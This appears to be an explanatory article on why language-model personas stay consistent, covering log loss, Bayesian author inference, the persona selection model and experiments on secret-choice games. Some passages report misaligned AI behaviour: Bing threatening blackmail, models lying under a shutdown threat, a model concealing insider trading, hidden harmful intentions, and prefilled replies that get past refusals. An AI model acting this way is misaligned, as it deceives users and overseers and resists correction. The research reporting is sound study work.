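# Does next-token prediction create a drive to keep a persona consistent?

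## How a language model comes to write as a particular character

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The models tend to continue a text in the way it began, so a few lines of pirate talk lead to more pirate talk, and a page by a cautious physician usually leads to another cautious paragraph about medicine. The character that a model's text expresses, with its stable traits, beliefs and manner of speaking, is usually called a persona. It is an open question why a persona holds steady once it has appeared, and whether anything beyond good prediction keeps it there.

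### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed list of many thousands. A common word is often a single token, while a rare surname may take four or five. At each step, the model takes the tokens so far, called the context, and outputs only the probability that each token on the list comes next.

In the first and longest phase of training, called pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous collection of existing documents. At each position, they compare its probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty, called the log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. In base 2, the penalty is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 6.6 bits for one in a hundred. Training then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the average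 penalty.

Average log loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Suppose that after some phrase "tea" follows 70 per cent of the time and "coffee" the other 30. A model that assigns them 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of about 0.88 bits. A model that assigns 0.99 to "tea" and 0.01 to "coffee" averages about 2 bits, because its loss is so large when "coffee" follows. The losses along a document add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the whole document. A model can therefore lower the total by using anything on the first page that helps to predict the tenth.

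To write text, a program has to pick each token using the model's probabilities. It can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). The University of Washington lecture *Large Language Models* illustrates the difference with the opening "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding continues it by saying that Paris is the capital of France. Unrestricted sampling can produce "accordion Tuesday gravel", because thousands of improbable tokens together hold a fair share of the probability. Most systems therefore exclude the least probable tokens or lower the "temperature", a setting that concentrates probability on the most probable ones.

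The program then appends the chosen token to the context and runs the network again. As generation continues, more of the context is the model's own output, whereas in pretraining the context is text that already existed. If the program draws "Yes" when "No" was nearly as probable, the "Yes" becomes as much a part of the context as anything the user typed, and every later prediction depends on it.

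### Why prediction calls for a speaker

Who is writing affects which words are likely to come next. A post on a home-repair forum might end with the unfinished sentence "The kitchen tap is still dripping, so tonight I'm going to". If the post opened with "Thirty years a plumber and I've never met a valve like this", a likely continuation is "pull the cartridge and look at the seat". If it opened with "First week in my own flat, please be kind", a likelier one is "put a bowl under it and ring my dad". A predictor that ignored who was speaking would have to spread its probability over both endings in each case, so its log loss would be higher than that of a predictor that used the opening.

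In dialogue and fiction, a model may have to keep track of several speakers who know and want different things. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had only been pretrained. The prompt begins a story in which Linda wants a reference from her ex-colleague David, who is secretly after the same job. In the model's continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference and Linda's chances fade. To predict this, the model has to account for what David wants and what Linda does not know.

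Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a model trained only on text never observes the writers' mental states, yet in predicting the next word it can infer properties of the agent likely to have produced the context, and those inferences then shape what it generates. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) connects this process to personas, which it defines as the hidden characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona, as long as persona and situation together predict the behaviour. Because these characteristics persist, inferring them makes the speaker's text easier to predict. This is a good reason to expect pretraining to produce something like a model of speakers, but it doesn't establish how much the model's predictions depend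 on real inference about the author and how much on simpler associations between words.

### Base models and assistants

A base model is a model that has only been through pretraining. It continues documents, so when given a question it may answer, or it may add four more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers can still get it to write as an assistant by giving it the right document. Marks and colleagues describe an early method that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, which made another helpful reply the most likely continuation.

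Post-training makes that arrangement permanent. Developers train the base model further, on example replies or by reinforcement learning (which strengthens outputs that earn a high score), until it produces helpful replies by default, in the character known as the assistant persona. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes a single steady "voice" as a strong objective of post-training, and argues that the model loses some of a base model's freedom to take on whatever personality fits the context. Because an assistant's consistency is partly a result of this training, it cannot show on its own what effect next-token prediction has.

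The raw material for a model's characters seems to come from pretraining. Researchers can often find a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, and can strengthen or weaken the trait by pushing the activity along or against that direction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found such directions within the first 0.22 per cent of the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model, and they kept most of their effect after post-training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the internal activity associated with many characters and found that models can represent a wide range of them but typically default to the assistant.

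Minder and colleagues changed the pretraining data itself. They inserted short first-person moral reflections, all in the voice of one synthetic persona, into about a tenth of the documents, and gave every model the same post-training. Models trained on the reflections throughout pretraining made fewer risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas than models trained on them only near the end. The gap was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 19 points for a larger model trained on more data. Adding the reflections only near the end was enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). The benefits shrank when the post-training examples did not match the persona, so post-training still had to connect the character learned in pretraining to the assistant.

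The model and the persona are different things, even after this training. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, compares the persona to Hamlet. We can sensibly discuss Hamlet's psychology even though he doesn't exist, without mistaking his beliefs for facts about the printed play. One model can write as both David and Linda, or write text that belongs to no particular character. When Marks and colleagues gave the post-trained Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, the model treated them as a fragment of a programmer's notebook file and filled in the rest of the file's technical details instead of writing a poem.

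### Bayes' rule

The leading account of how the assistant persona arises borrows its form from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Take two rival hypotheses. Before the evidence comes in, one is some number of times as probable as the other; that ratio is the prior odds. The evidence matters only through how much more probable it would be under one hypothesis than under the other, which is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds:

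posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If the prior odds are 1 to 4 in favour of the first hypothesis, and the evidence is eight times as probable under it as under the second, multiplying the odds by eight gives posterior odds of 2 to 1 in its favour. On a logarithmic scale this multiplication becomes addition, so independent pieces of evidence add up.

### The persona selection model

The idea that a language model can write as many different characters took shape in 2022, in Andreas's paper and in "Simulators", an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. "Simulators" compares a predictive model to the laws of physics, which govern everything that happens but have no goals, although the creatures subject to them may have some. On this view, the network is a simulator, the characters in its text are simulations, and any goals belong to the characters. The same network will just as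 readily write as a character with the opposite goals.

The essay was mostly about base models. In February 2026, Marks and colleagues extended the picture to assistants and called it the persona selection model. *The persona selection model* sets it out formally. In pretraining, a language model learns a distribution over personas, which includes a range of hypotheses about what the assistant might be like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then acts as evidence, adding weight to hypotheses under which the assistant would have given that reply and reducing the weight of the others. The result is a posterior distribution, which the context of a particular conversation can shift again. To predict an AI assistant's behaviour, one should therefore ask what the assistant character would do. The theory does not require this character to be the same in every context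 or to explain everything.

Some of the evidence comes from odd patterns of generalisation. A model trained to slip security holes into code can end up expressing a wish to harm people, and one trained to use archaic bird names may go on to state that the United States has 38 states. Both results make sense if training is evidence about a character, because a person who sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious, and a person who uses those bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century. When the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, the code is no longer a sign of malice, and the broader bad behaviour does not appear. Marks and colleagues also cite the way Claude models write of "our ancestors" craving sugar, which probably nobody trained them to do. Studies of networks' internals suggest that models use the same representations for the assistant as for other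 characters. In GPT-4o, one internal feature that drives this kind of misbehaviour is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary documents.

Most of these results were known before anyone wrote the theory down, and the theory is worryingly flexible. For example, well-meaning beginners write plenty of insecure code, so if the models had stayed benign, a supporter of the theory could have said that the training data suggested an amateur author.

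If the assistant's character comes from pretraining, the base model should be able to recognise traits that the assistant expresses only faintly. Amram (2026) tested this new prediction in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*. Amram told a small post-trained model that it secretly wished to harm the user but should act helpful and harmless, collected its answers to everyday dilemmas, and removed any that looked suspicious. Amram then measured the likelihood that the corresponding base model assigned to each answer, first after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and then after a neutral one, and added up the log likelihood ratios over thirty answers, following Bayes' rule. The totals separated the secretly harmful model from an ordinary one with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When asked directly which assistant had written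 the answers, the model that wrote them scored 0.36 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.48.

This supports continuity between the base model and the assistant, but only to a degree. When given number sequences instead of prose, the base model could not tell a secretly harmful assistant from a secretly friendly one (0.52). In a related test with owl-loving and eagle-loving assistants, the base model could no longer tell them apart by their prose once they were told not to mention their animal. Some of what the base model picks up may therefore be vocabulary rather than character.

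Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They leave open whether an AI assistant contains any agency outside the assistant persona, where agency means roughly having preferences about the future and acting to fulfil them. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature in a mask, which has its own aims and only plays the assistant. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. In between, post-training might build a simple router that picks whichever persona serves some trained purpose, such as keeping users engaged, even if no persona has that purpose.

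In one experiment, Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that promised a pleasant task (a dice problem) if a coin came up heads and a repugnant one (planning to poison a city's water) if it came up tails. They cut the message off just before the result. The post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across fifty variants, the post-trained model kept favouring the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically stayed near even odds. So post-training had shifted predictions even in the user's text. The network might have preferences of its own, or the assistant's traits might have carried over into everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues do not think the result settles much.

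### A drive for self-consistency?

The evidence on how firmly a persona holds is mixed. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered "No", and then took the answer back. Yet if someone writes the first words of the assistant's reply, such as "Sure, I'm happy to help you", the model will often go on to help with a request it would otherwise have refused. Marks and colleagues note that models sometimes go to great lengths to stay consistent with themselves. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, proposes a stronger hypothesis, that personas are "basins of attraction", or stable regions in the space of possible characters. If that is right, a model pushed slightly away from its persona should tend to return to it.

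Feng and Radmard (2025) found that models pick up a persona even from yes-or-no answers to nonsensical questions. In *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, they write that the assistant's character is subject to "a drive for self-consistency". A model that predicts well will usually continue a character because the context makes that the most likely continuation. It is much less clear whether prediction alone can also create a drive.

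## Consistency, self-reinforcement and drive

Suppose a language model plays an innkeeper in a text adventure, and the innkeeper grumbles when the player arrives and is still grumbling twenty replies later. Someone who attributes this to a drive to keep the persona could mean one of three things, and each needs different evidence.

### Three meanings

The weakest is predictive consistency, in which the model continues in character because the context makes that the most likely continuation. Twenty grumpy replies from an innkeeper are strong evidence that he is a grumpy character, and such characters usually stay grumpy. If a messenger then tells him that his lost son is alive, the same model should make him laugh or weep, because characters in stories usually react that way to such news.

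Self-conditioning is the effect of a model's earlier output, which stays in the context, on its later output. Suppose the prompt mentions only "an innkeeper", and that grumpy and jolly innkeepers are equally common in fiction. The first sampled line is "What do you want?", which is four times as likely from a grumpy innkeeper as from a jolly one. By Bayes' rule, the odds are now 4 to 1 that he is grumpy. A second line that is also four times as likely from a grumpy innkeeper raises the odds to 16 to 1. On another run, the first line might have been cheerful, and the innkeeper would have grown steadily jollier. The persona becomes firmer in each run, although both personas were equally likely at the start.

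A perfect predictor would also condition on its own earlier output if a program used it to generate text. Self-conditioning is therefore not a sign of a fault or a preference, unless the model's earlier output changes its predictions more than it should.

A drive is a tendency to keep a persona beyond what the evidence in the context warrants, even when doing so has a downside or something disrupts the persona. A model with a drive might keep the innkeeper grumpy even after the news about his son. A drive doesn't require feelings or plans, just as a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees without either. But persistence alone isn't enough to show that a model has a drive. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) makes a similar point about goals: a model with no objective of its own will also continue a text until it produces the token that ends it.

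### Four tests

To find a drive, experimenters have to catch a model keeping a persona that a good predictor would let go.

One way to test for a drive is to check whether the model gives its own words more weight than identical words from someone else. But a standard language model has no record of who wrote what, apart from the labels in the text. Its internal state depends on the tokens in the context, so the same words in the same place lead to the same predictions, whether the model or the experimenter wrote them. The experimenter can instead change the label, for example by attributing a complaint made by the model's innkeeper character to a guest. Even without a drive, this should change a good predictor's output, because a guest's complaint is poor evidence of the innkeeper's temper. The result would point to a drive only if the model gave its own words more weight than this difference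 in evidence explains.

Another test is whether the model gives up accuracy or reward to stay in character. Suppose that 5 per cent of the grumpy innkeepers in a collection of stories turn out to be kind, but a model gives this outcome a probability of 1 per cent. When an innkeeper does turn out to be kind, the model's loss is 6.6 bits instead of 4.3. Averaged over all the stories, its loss is about 0.06 bits per innkeeper higher than if it had predicted 5 per cent. A drive would make the model consistently underestimate how often characters change, whereas a poor predictor would make errors in both directions. Offering points for an out-of-character answer tests whether the model gives up reward, but only if the model otherwise tries to earn points. A base model will write whatever the character would do when offered them.

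Experimenters can also disturb the persona and see whether it comes back. If they insert one jolly line into the innkeeper's part, his bad temper will probably return, but accurate prediction alone would explain that, because twenty grumpy replies still outweigh one jolly one. The idea that personas are "basins of attraction" needs evidence from disturbances large enough to change the best prediction.

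Finally, a model might discount evidence against the persona. Suppose the innkeeper is equally likely to be grumpy or jolly. The story then includes a clue that is eight times as likely if he is grumpy, followed by one that is eight times as likely if he is jolly. The odds that he is grumpy should rise to 8 to 1 and then fall back to even. If they fall only to 4 to 1, the model has discounted the second clue. The experimenter should repeat the test with the clues reversed, because some models may give more weight to whatever came first. A model that underrates both clues equally updates too little, but it isn't favoring the persona.

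| Test | Predictive consistency | Self-conditioning | Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model weigh its own words more than identical words from someone else? | No, after allowing for who is speaking | No, but its own words pile up with every reply | Yes |
| Does it give up accuracy or reward to stay in character? | Not accuracy, and a reward only where the character would refuse it | Not systematically, though the effects of an unlucky early draw can last | Yes |
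| Does it return to the persona after a disturbance? | Only if the context still favours that persona | Less and less, once it has written several lines in the new manner | Yes, even if the context favours a change |
| Does it discount evidence against the persona more than evidence for it? | No | No, but it keeps adding lines that support the persona | Yes |

Single replies are a poor basis for any of these tests. Shkolnikov gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. When the sampling settings allowed the false answer, about one answer in five was false, sometimes even though the model had assigned the true answer a higher probability. An innkeeper's sudden cheerfulness may also be an accident of sampling, so it is better to measure the model's probabilities directly.

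Another of Shkolnikov's experiments comes close to testing whether models stay in character when doing so has a downside. The models played Alpha, a fictional trading system that had traded on an inside tip, and had to report whether it had received non-public information. Shkolnikov told them that Alpha's gains were not theirs and that they would get a separate score of their own. When Alpha's interest and the score conflicted, the models' preferences moved towards the score, by about 5 percentage points for Gemma and 8 for Qwen. A strong drive to serve the character would produce the opposite. But in a related comparison, making Alpha a profit-maximiser slightly increased concealment even when concealment would forfeit the profits. That looks like staying in character despite the loss, although it may only reflect how secretive profit-hungry traders tend to be in the training text. Both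 comparisons were exploratory, and the models did not reliably register which answer would cost Alpha money.

### When a good predictor breaks character

The narrator of a detective novel may seem honest for two hundred pages and then confess to being the poisoner. A perfect predictor would give some probability to a lying narrator from the first page, because such novels exist, and would raise it as the clues mounted. After the confession, it would immediately stop predicting an honest narrator, but it would still be continuing the work of the same author, who had planned the deception all along. So a model can keep the author's persona consistent by abandoning the honest narrator's.

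Suppose a model is predicting a diary whose writer is cheerful on Monday and bleak on Thursday, after a funeral. By Minder and colleagues' definition, this is still one persona. A model that kept the diarist cheerful after the funeral would be wrongly treating a mood as a trait. Moods also pass, so a good predictor will expect some of the cheer to return within a few weeks. In the disturbance test, this recovery would look just like a drive to keep the persona consistent. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to know how quickly real diarists recover.

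In a transcript with two speakers, the voice should change whenever the speaker does. When a base model writes both Linda and David, as in the story about the job reference, it generates both characters' words. If David began to talk like Linda, the model would be predicting badly, even if the text became more consistent. A test of whether a model favours its own words therefore has to compare the words of a single character, because the model may have written every character's words.

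If a user tells the model to play a con man who gives a new account of his childhood whenever anyone asks, the model has to contradict itself to stay in character. Repeating an earlier account would make its statements agree but break the persona. Many experiments measure only whether a model's statements agree, so they cannot distinguish keeping a character from copying earlier text.

A chatbot can also drift from its assigned character. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, point out that the opening prompt only sketches a character, which the conversation then extends or overwrites. They discuss Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 told a user that it was in love and threatened others with blackmail. The rejected lover is a stock figure in fiction, so once a conversation starts to resemble a love story, the things such a character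 would say become more probable. Predicting text consistent with the conversation had led the chatbot away from the persona its developers wanted.

### Twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to examine how much of a character is settled at any moment. Suppose a chatbot thinks of an object and a user tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. The chatbot answers that the object is not alive, that it is smaller than a car and that people keep it in the kitchen. The user gives up, and the chatbot says it was a kettle. The user then regenerates that last reply, and the chatbot says it was a toaster. Both objects fit every earlier answer, but an honest player who had settled on a kettle at the start could not have said "toaster".

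Shanahan and colleagues describe the possible objects as being in "superposition", a term borrowed from quantum physics. Each answer rules out the objects that no longer fit, and the final reply picks one of those that remain. The term describes the chatbot's behaviour, and they don't claim that the network contains a list of objects. They think the same holds for roles, and that the model never commits to one fully specified character but keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which describes a classroom version of the demonstration, likens it to the "surprise" version of the game told by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which the players agree on no object beforehand and each answer only has to fit the earlier ones.

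A chatbot can therefore be perfectly consistent with the visible text without having committed to anything beyond it. Regeneration shows this. Both final replies start from the same conversation, and so from the same internal state, which means the difference between "kettle" and "toaster" can only come from the random draw. Even if the chatbot had said "kettle" every time, that would not prove it had chosen earlier, since "kettle" might just be what it says after those answers.

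### Experiments on hidden choices

Some tests cannot detect whether a model has made a hidden choice. In the twenty-questions task of the benchmark *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a model has to pick a secret word from a fixed list, and it loses as soon as one of its answers contradicts the others. A model that never picked a word could get a perfect score by checking each answer against the earlier ones.

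In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, supplied a reply in which the model said it had done so, and then asked whether the number was, say, 4. They asked each model about each of the ten numbers 200 times, each time in a separate conversation. If a player has picked a number and answers honestly, the probabilities of a "yes" to the ten questions must add up to 1. For eleven of the models, the total was below 0.05, because they answered "no" to almost every question.

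But this total also depends on how well the model predicts honest players. A model that hasn't picked a number could score a perfect 1 by answering "yes" to each question one time in ten, which is roughly what a good predictor of honest players should do. A total near zero is therefore also a failure of prediction. A total near 1 is weak evidence of commitment. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.09 with ten numbers to choose from, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty.

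Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with other objects by size, weight and similar properties. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 13.5 per cent of 200 games, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in every game. They attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stable secret object. Yet GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5 per cent of games when they told it which object it had and gave it the correct rankings, so many of the contradictions must come from difficulty with the comparisons themselves.

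Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tracked the model's supposed choice through a game. After each turn, they copied the conversation, asked in the copy which of ten items the model had selected, and then continued the original. GPT-4o's answer changed in 43 per cent of turns when the items were numbers and in 23 per cent when they were more varied. Across models and games, the rate ranged from 11 to 100 per cent. Luo and colleagues interpret these changes as drift in the model's internal belief about its target.

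Shkolnikov disputes that there was any such belief to drift, and tested this by giving Gemma and Qwen ten numbered options and telling them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every game consists of the same tokens up to this point, so the model is in the same state each time and cannot have chosen option 3 in one game and option 7 in another. When Shkolnikov later asked for the choice, the answers included all ten options, and repeated questions produced the kind of drift Luo and colleagues had reported. After Shkolnikov added a sentence identifying option 8 as the secret choice, the models assigned option 8 a probability of about 99.9 per cent, and the drift almost disappeared.

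In another version, the program drew a choice from the model's own probabilities and wrote it into the conversation. The model then favoured that choice in about 99 per cent of cases, and its explanations matched it too. This is a very pure form of self-conditioning, because the draw could easily have gone another way, yet the model kept to it once it was in the text. The result gives no sign of a drive, because the model kept just as closely to a choice that the experimenter wrote in. But both figures are so close to 100 per cent that a slight preference for the model's own choices would be hard to detect.

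Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove that models that see only the public conversation cannot reliably stay consistent with a secret that can differ from game to game. Suppose a model hosts a game of hangman, and the six blanks could still stand for "planet" or "puzzle". If the player guesses N, the model must say yes if the word is "planet" and no if it is "puzzle". But the conversation so far is the same in both cases, so the model says yes with the same probability in both and cannot be reliably right in both. This limit does not apply to a model that always plays "planet", which could stay consistent without memory.

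Baldelli and colleagues then had four open models host hangman or play a patient with an undisclosed illness. After four turns, they copied the conversation, asked for the secret in one copy, and in the others asked about five candidates that still fitted. A model passed if it said yes only to the secret it had revealed. When the models had only the public conversation, they passed in 2 to 26 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the game. When their private reasoning from earlier turns stayed in the context, they passed in 16 to 98 per cent. The team also found a commercial chatbot, Gemini 3, switching words. A summary of its reasoning showed it choosing "GALAXY", but when the user guessed A, it reasoned from "JUNGLE" and replied that there was no A.

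Shanahan and colleagues noted in 2023 that a simple remedy is to let the model record its choice where the user cannot see it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a guide for developers, describes how some Claude models can now keep their reasoning from earlier turns in the context. If such a model writes "galaxy" in its reasoning, the game has an actual secret word, which the model can consult on every turn.

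A threat can make a model inconsistent even about a choice it has written down. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) made models state their secret object in a separate field of every reply, then copied the conversation and asked about each remaining candidate in its own copy. With no threat in the prompt, no model denied every candidate. When the prompt said that a losing model would be shut down, Qwen-3-235B denied them all in 42 per cent of games and Gemini-2.5-Flash in about 27 per cent, while GPT-4o never did. This count does not distinguish a model that lied about its object from one that switched to another. Either way, two of the three models were often inconsistent under threat, which is evidence against a strong drive to stay consistent with what they have said. However, a character who fears being shut down might well lie, and a good predictor would write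 him that way.

However, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude can represent a concept internally without putting it into words. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) found that, within a single reply, a model's leaning towards its final answer settles before the answer appears. Both findings are compatible with Shkolnikov's argument, because the tokens so far can produce a definite leaning as long as the same tokens produce the same leaning in every game.

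Details about a character may likewise be undecided until the model writes them, and a second run may give a different answer about whether the innkeeper has a brother. The assistant persona is more settled because post-training has changed the weights, so the same traits can appear in every conversation without anyone mentioning them. Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models. In both base and post-trained models, a drive could only preserve traits already in the weights or the context, including any hidden reasoning in the context.

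## From predicting text to inferring its author

A model trained to predict text should write as if it had estimated who was speaking. Its loss is lowest when its probabilities are accurate. Text comes from many authors, and each stays much the same for the length of a document, so the accurate probabilities are an average of what the possible authors would write, weighted by how well each author fits the context. Trained networks come close to this average, but only experiments can show how close. The rest of the argument is mathematics plus the assumption about authors.

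### An average over authors

Take any one context. Let q(x) be the true probability that token x comes next, and p(x) the model's probability. Adding up over all tokens, the expected log loss is

expected loss = −Σ q(x) log p(x) = H(q) + D(q‖p)

H(q) is the entropy, the loss that even a perfect predictor has because text is partly unpredictable. D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from wrong probabilities. It is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. For the model in the earlier example that assigned "tea" a probability close to 1, the divergence is about 1.12 bits.

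In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) apply this to every position in a document. The total loss is lowest only when the model assigns the true next-token probabilities after every context that occurs in the training text. Contexts that never occur there don't affect the loss.

Riechers and colleagues also describe training text as "non-ergodic", which means that the statistics of one document differ from those of the whole collection. A Harry Potter novel keeps mentioning Mr Dursley and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* keeps mentioning Mr Wonka, although both names are rare in the collection as a whole. If a stands for an author and p(a) for that author's share of the documents, the probability of a document is

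p(document) = Σ p(a) × p(document | a)

where the sum now runs over authors. The probability of the next token is the probability of the context followed by that token, divided by the probability of the context alone. Writing the numerator as a sum over authors gives

p(next | context) = Σ p(next | a, context) × p(a) × p(context | a) / p(context)

By Bayes' rule, the last three terms together are p(a | context), the posterior probability of the author. So

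p(next | context) = Σ p(next | a, context) × p(a | context)

Statisticians call this a mixture. It weights each author's prediction by how probable that author is, given the text so far. These probabilities, called the posterior, are useful because the author stays the same from one sentence to the next. If a new author were picked at random for every sentence, the earlier sentences would not help predict the next one.

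*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions under which a trained model matches the mixture exactly. The training sequences must come from a process that first draws a hidden source from a fixed distribution and then draws the text from that source. Training also needs infinite data, infinite model capacity and perfect optimisation. With anything less, the model only approximates the mixture.

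### Three letter-writers

Suppose a newspaper receives letters from three kinds of authors. Polite authors write 70 per cent of the letters, rude authors 10 per cent and changeable authors 20 per cent. The probability that a sentence is rude is 0.05 for a polite author, 0.8 for a rude one and 0.5 for a changeable one, whatever the author wrote before. Before reading a letter, a perfect predictor gives a rude sentence a probability of 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.215. If the letter then opens with three rude sentences, the predictor's probabilities change as follows.

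| Rude sentences so far | Polite author | Rude author | Changeable author | Next sentence is rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.215 |
| 1 | 0.163 | 0.372 | 0.465 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.553 | 0.432 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.671 | 0.328 | 0.70 |

The rude persona becomes much firmer, although the predictor has no preference for rudeness or consistency. The changeable author still has about a third of the posterior probability. If the fourth sentence is polite, the changeable author becomes the most likely of the three, at 0.55, and the probability of another rude sentence falls to 0.63.

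The predictor never gives another rude sentence a probability above 0.8, however many the letter already contains, because even rude authors are civil in one sentence out of five. A model that gave 0.9 would be more consistent than any of the newspaper's letter writers, and its loss would be higher. The prediction also depends on the other authors. Without the changeable authors, the same three rude sentences would raise the probability of a fourth to 0.80 instead of 0.70. A good predictor therefore gets its consistency from the people in its training data and is no more consistent than they are.

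Riechers and colleagues saw this dependence in small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. They trained the networks on sequences of coin flips, where each sequence came from one coin drawn from a bag of coins with different biases. When they tested the networks on a fair coin, the loss rose at first because the early flips made a biased coin look likely, then fell as heads and tails evened out. The mixture formula predicted these loss curves, which changed with the number of coins in the bag.

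### An encyclopedia with three types of authors

Andreas tested the argument on an imaginary encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where they conflict. The three types are equally common, and each article consists of ten statements by one author. Andreas trained a small recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries a summary forward, on 10,000 of these articles without author labels.

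Of the articles the network then generated, 31 per cent fitted an A-type author, 33 per cent fitted a B-type author and 36 per cent fitted only an O-type author. The network mixed the two sets of beliefs in about a third of its articles, matching the proportion of authors who did so. A network that ignored authorship would have mixed them in most articles.

Andreas could also read the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token, with 98 per cent accuracy. That is about as good as possible if the two sets don't overlap and O-type authors draw on both equally, because one O-type author in 16 will by chance have used only one set in the first five statements, and will look just like an A-type or B-type author. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for A-type articles, it wrote as an A-type author 89 per cent of the time and as an O-type author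 otherwise, so the information about authorship affected what the network wrote.

### Author, topic or task?

The articles in this encyclopedia differed only in their authors, so the network had nothing else to infer. Real documents also differ in topic, format and purpose, and the mixture formula still holds if a stands for any of these. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, found that different researchers had treated the hidden variable as a pattern of transitions between words, a topic or a task. Andreas acknowledges that some training text comes from automated processes and has no author with anything to communicate.

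A model can track a story's changing mood, which clearly isn't a trait of the author. In *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), a language model read stories one sentence at a time and rated after each sentence how happy, sad or frightening the story was. In one story, the happiness rating dropped when the hero fell into a hole and recovered when he rescued some frightened creatures trapped there, though the author's personality presumably stayed the same. Bigelow and colleagues could predict the ratings with a linear formula from the model's internal activity while it read the story, before anyone asked it about emotions.

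A model can infer both the author and the topic. Riechers and colleagues suggest that a reader narrows down the language, then the genre, the author and the author's attitude. Three rude sentences about parking in a letter might come from a rude person, or from a polite person who has just had another parking fine. The rude person is more likely to stay rude when the letter moves to another subject.

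A benchmark by Lin and colleagues, which Andreas discusses, gives some evidence that the implied author affects a model's answers. It consists of questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, about 38 per cent of the model's answers were truthful. The share rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20 per cent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither of these two prompts contained information about the questions. However, the professor prompt also described a wish to answer truthfully, so the model may partly have been responding to a description of the task.

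If pretraining produces a mixture of personas, a detailed description of one person should narrow it. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* recommends a long narrative backstory to limit a base model to roughly one individual.

### Prompts that resemble no document

Users write many prompts unlike any context in the training data, and how a model responds to such prompts has no effect on its training loss. For example, a typical few-shot prompt lists unrelated examples in a way that hardly any document does. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) works out when a perfect predictor of ordinary documents would still infer the right source from such a prompt.

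Xie and colleagues used hidden Markov models. In these models, a process moves at random between hidden states, each of which produces visible tokens, and the next state depends only on the current one. For example, a letter-writer might drift between good and bad moods while readers see only the sentences. In their set-up, each document also has a hidden "concept", which stays fixed throughout and determines how likely each move between states is. The concept is like the letter-writer's persona, and the hidden state is like the current mood. In their illustration, the concept behind short biographies leads from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation.

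Suppose a prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", on separate lines. Each line fits the biography concept, but a biography would hardly ever jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". These jumps are improbable even under the right concept, so they can lead the predictor to infer the wrong one.

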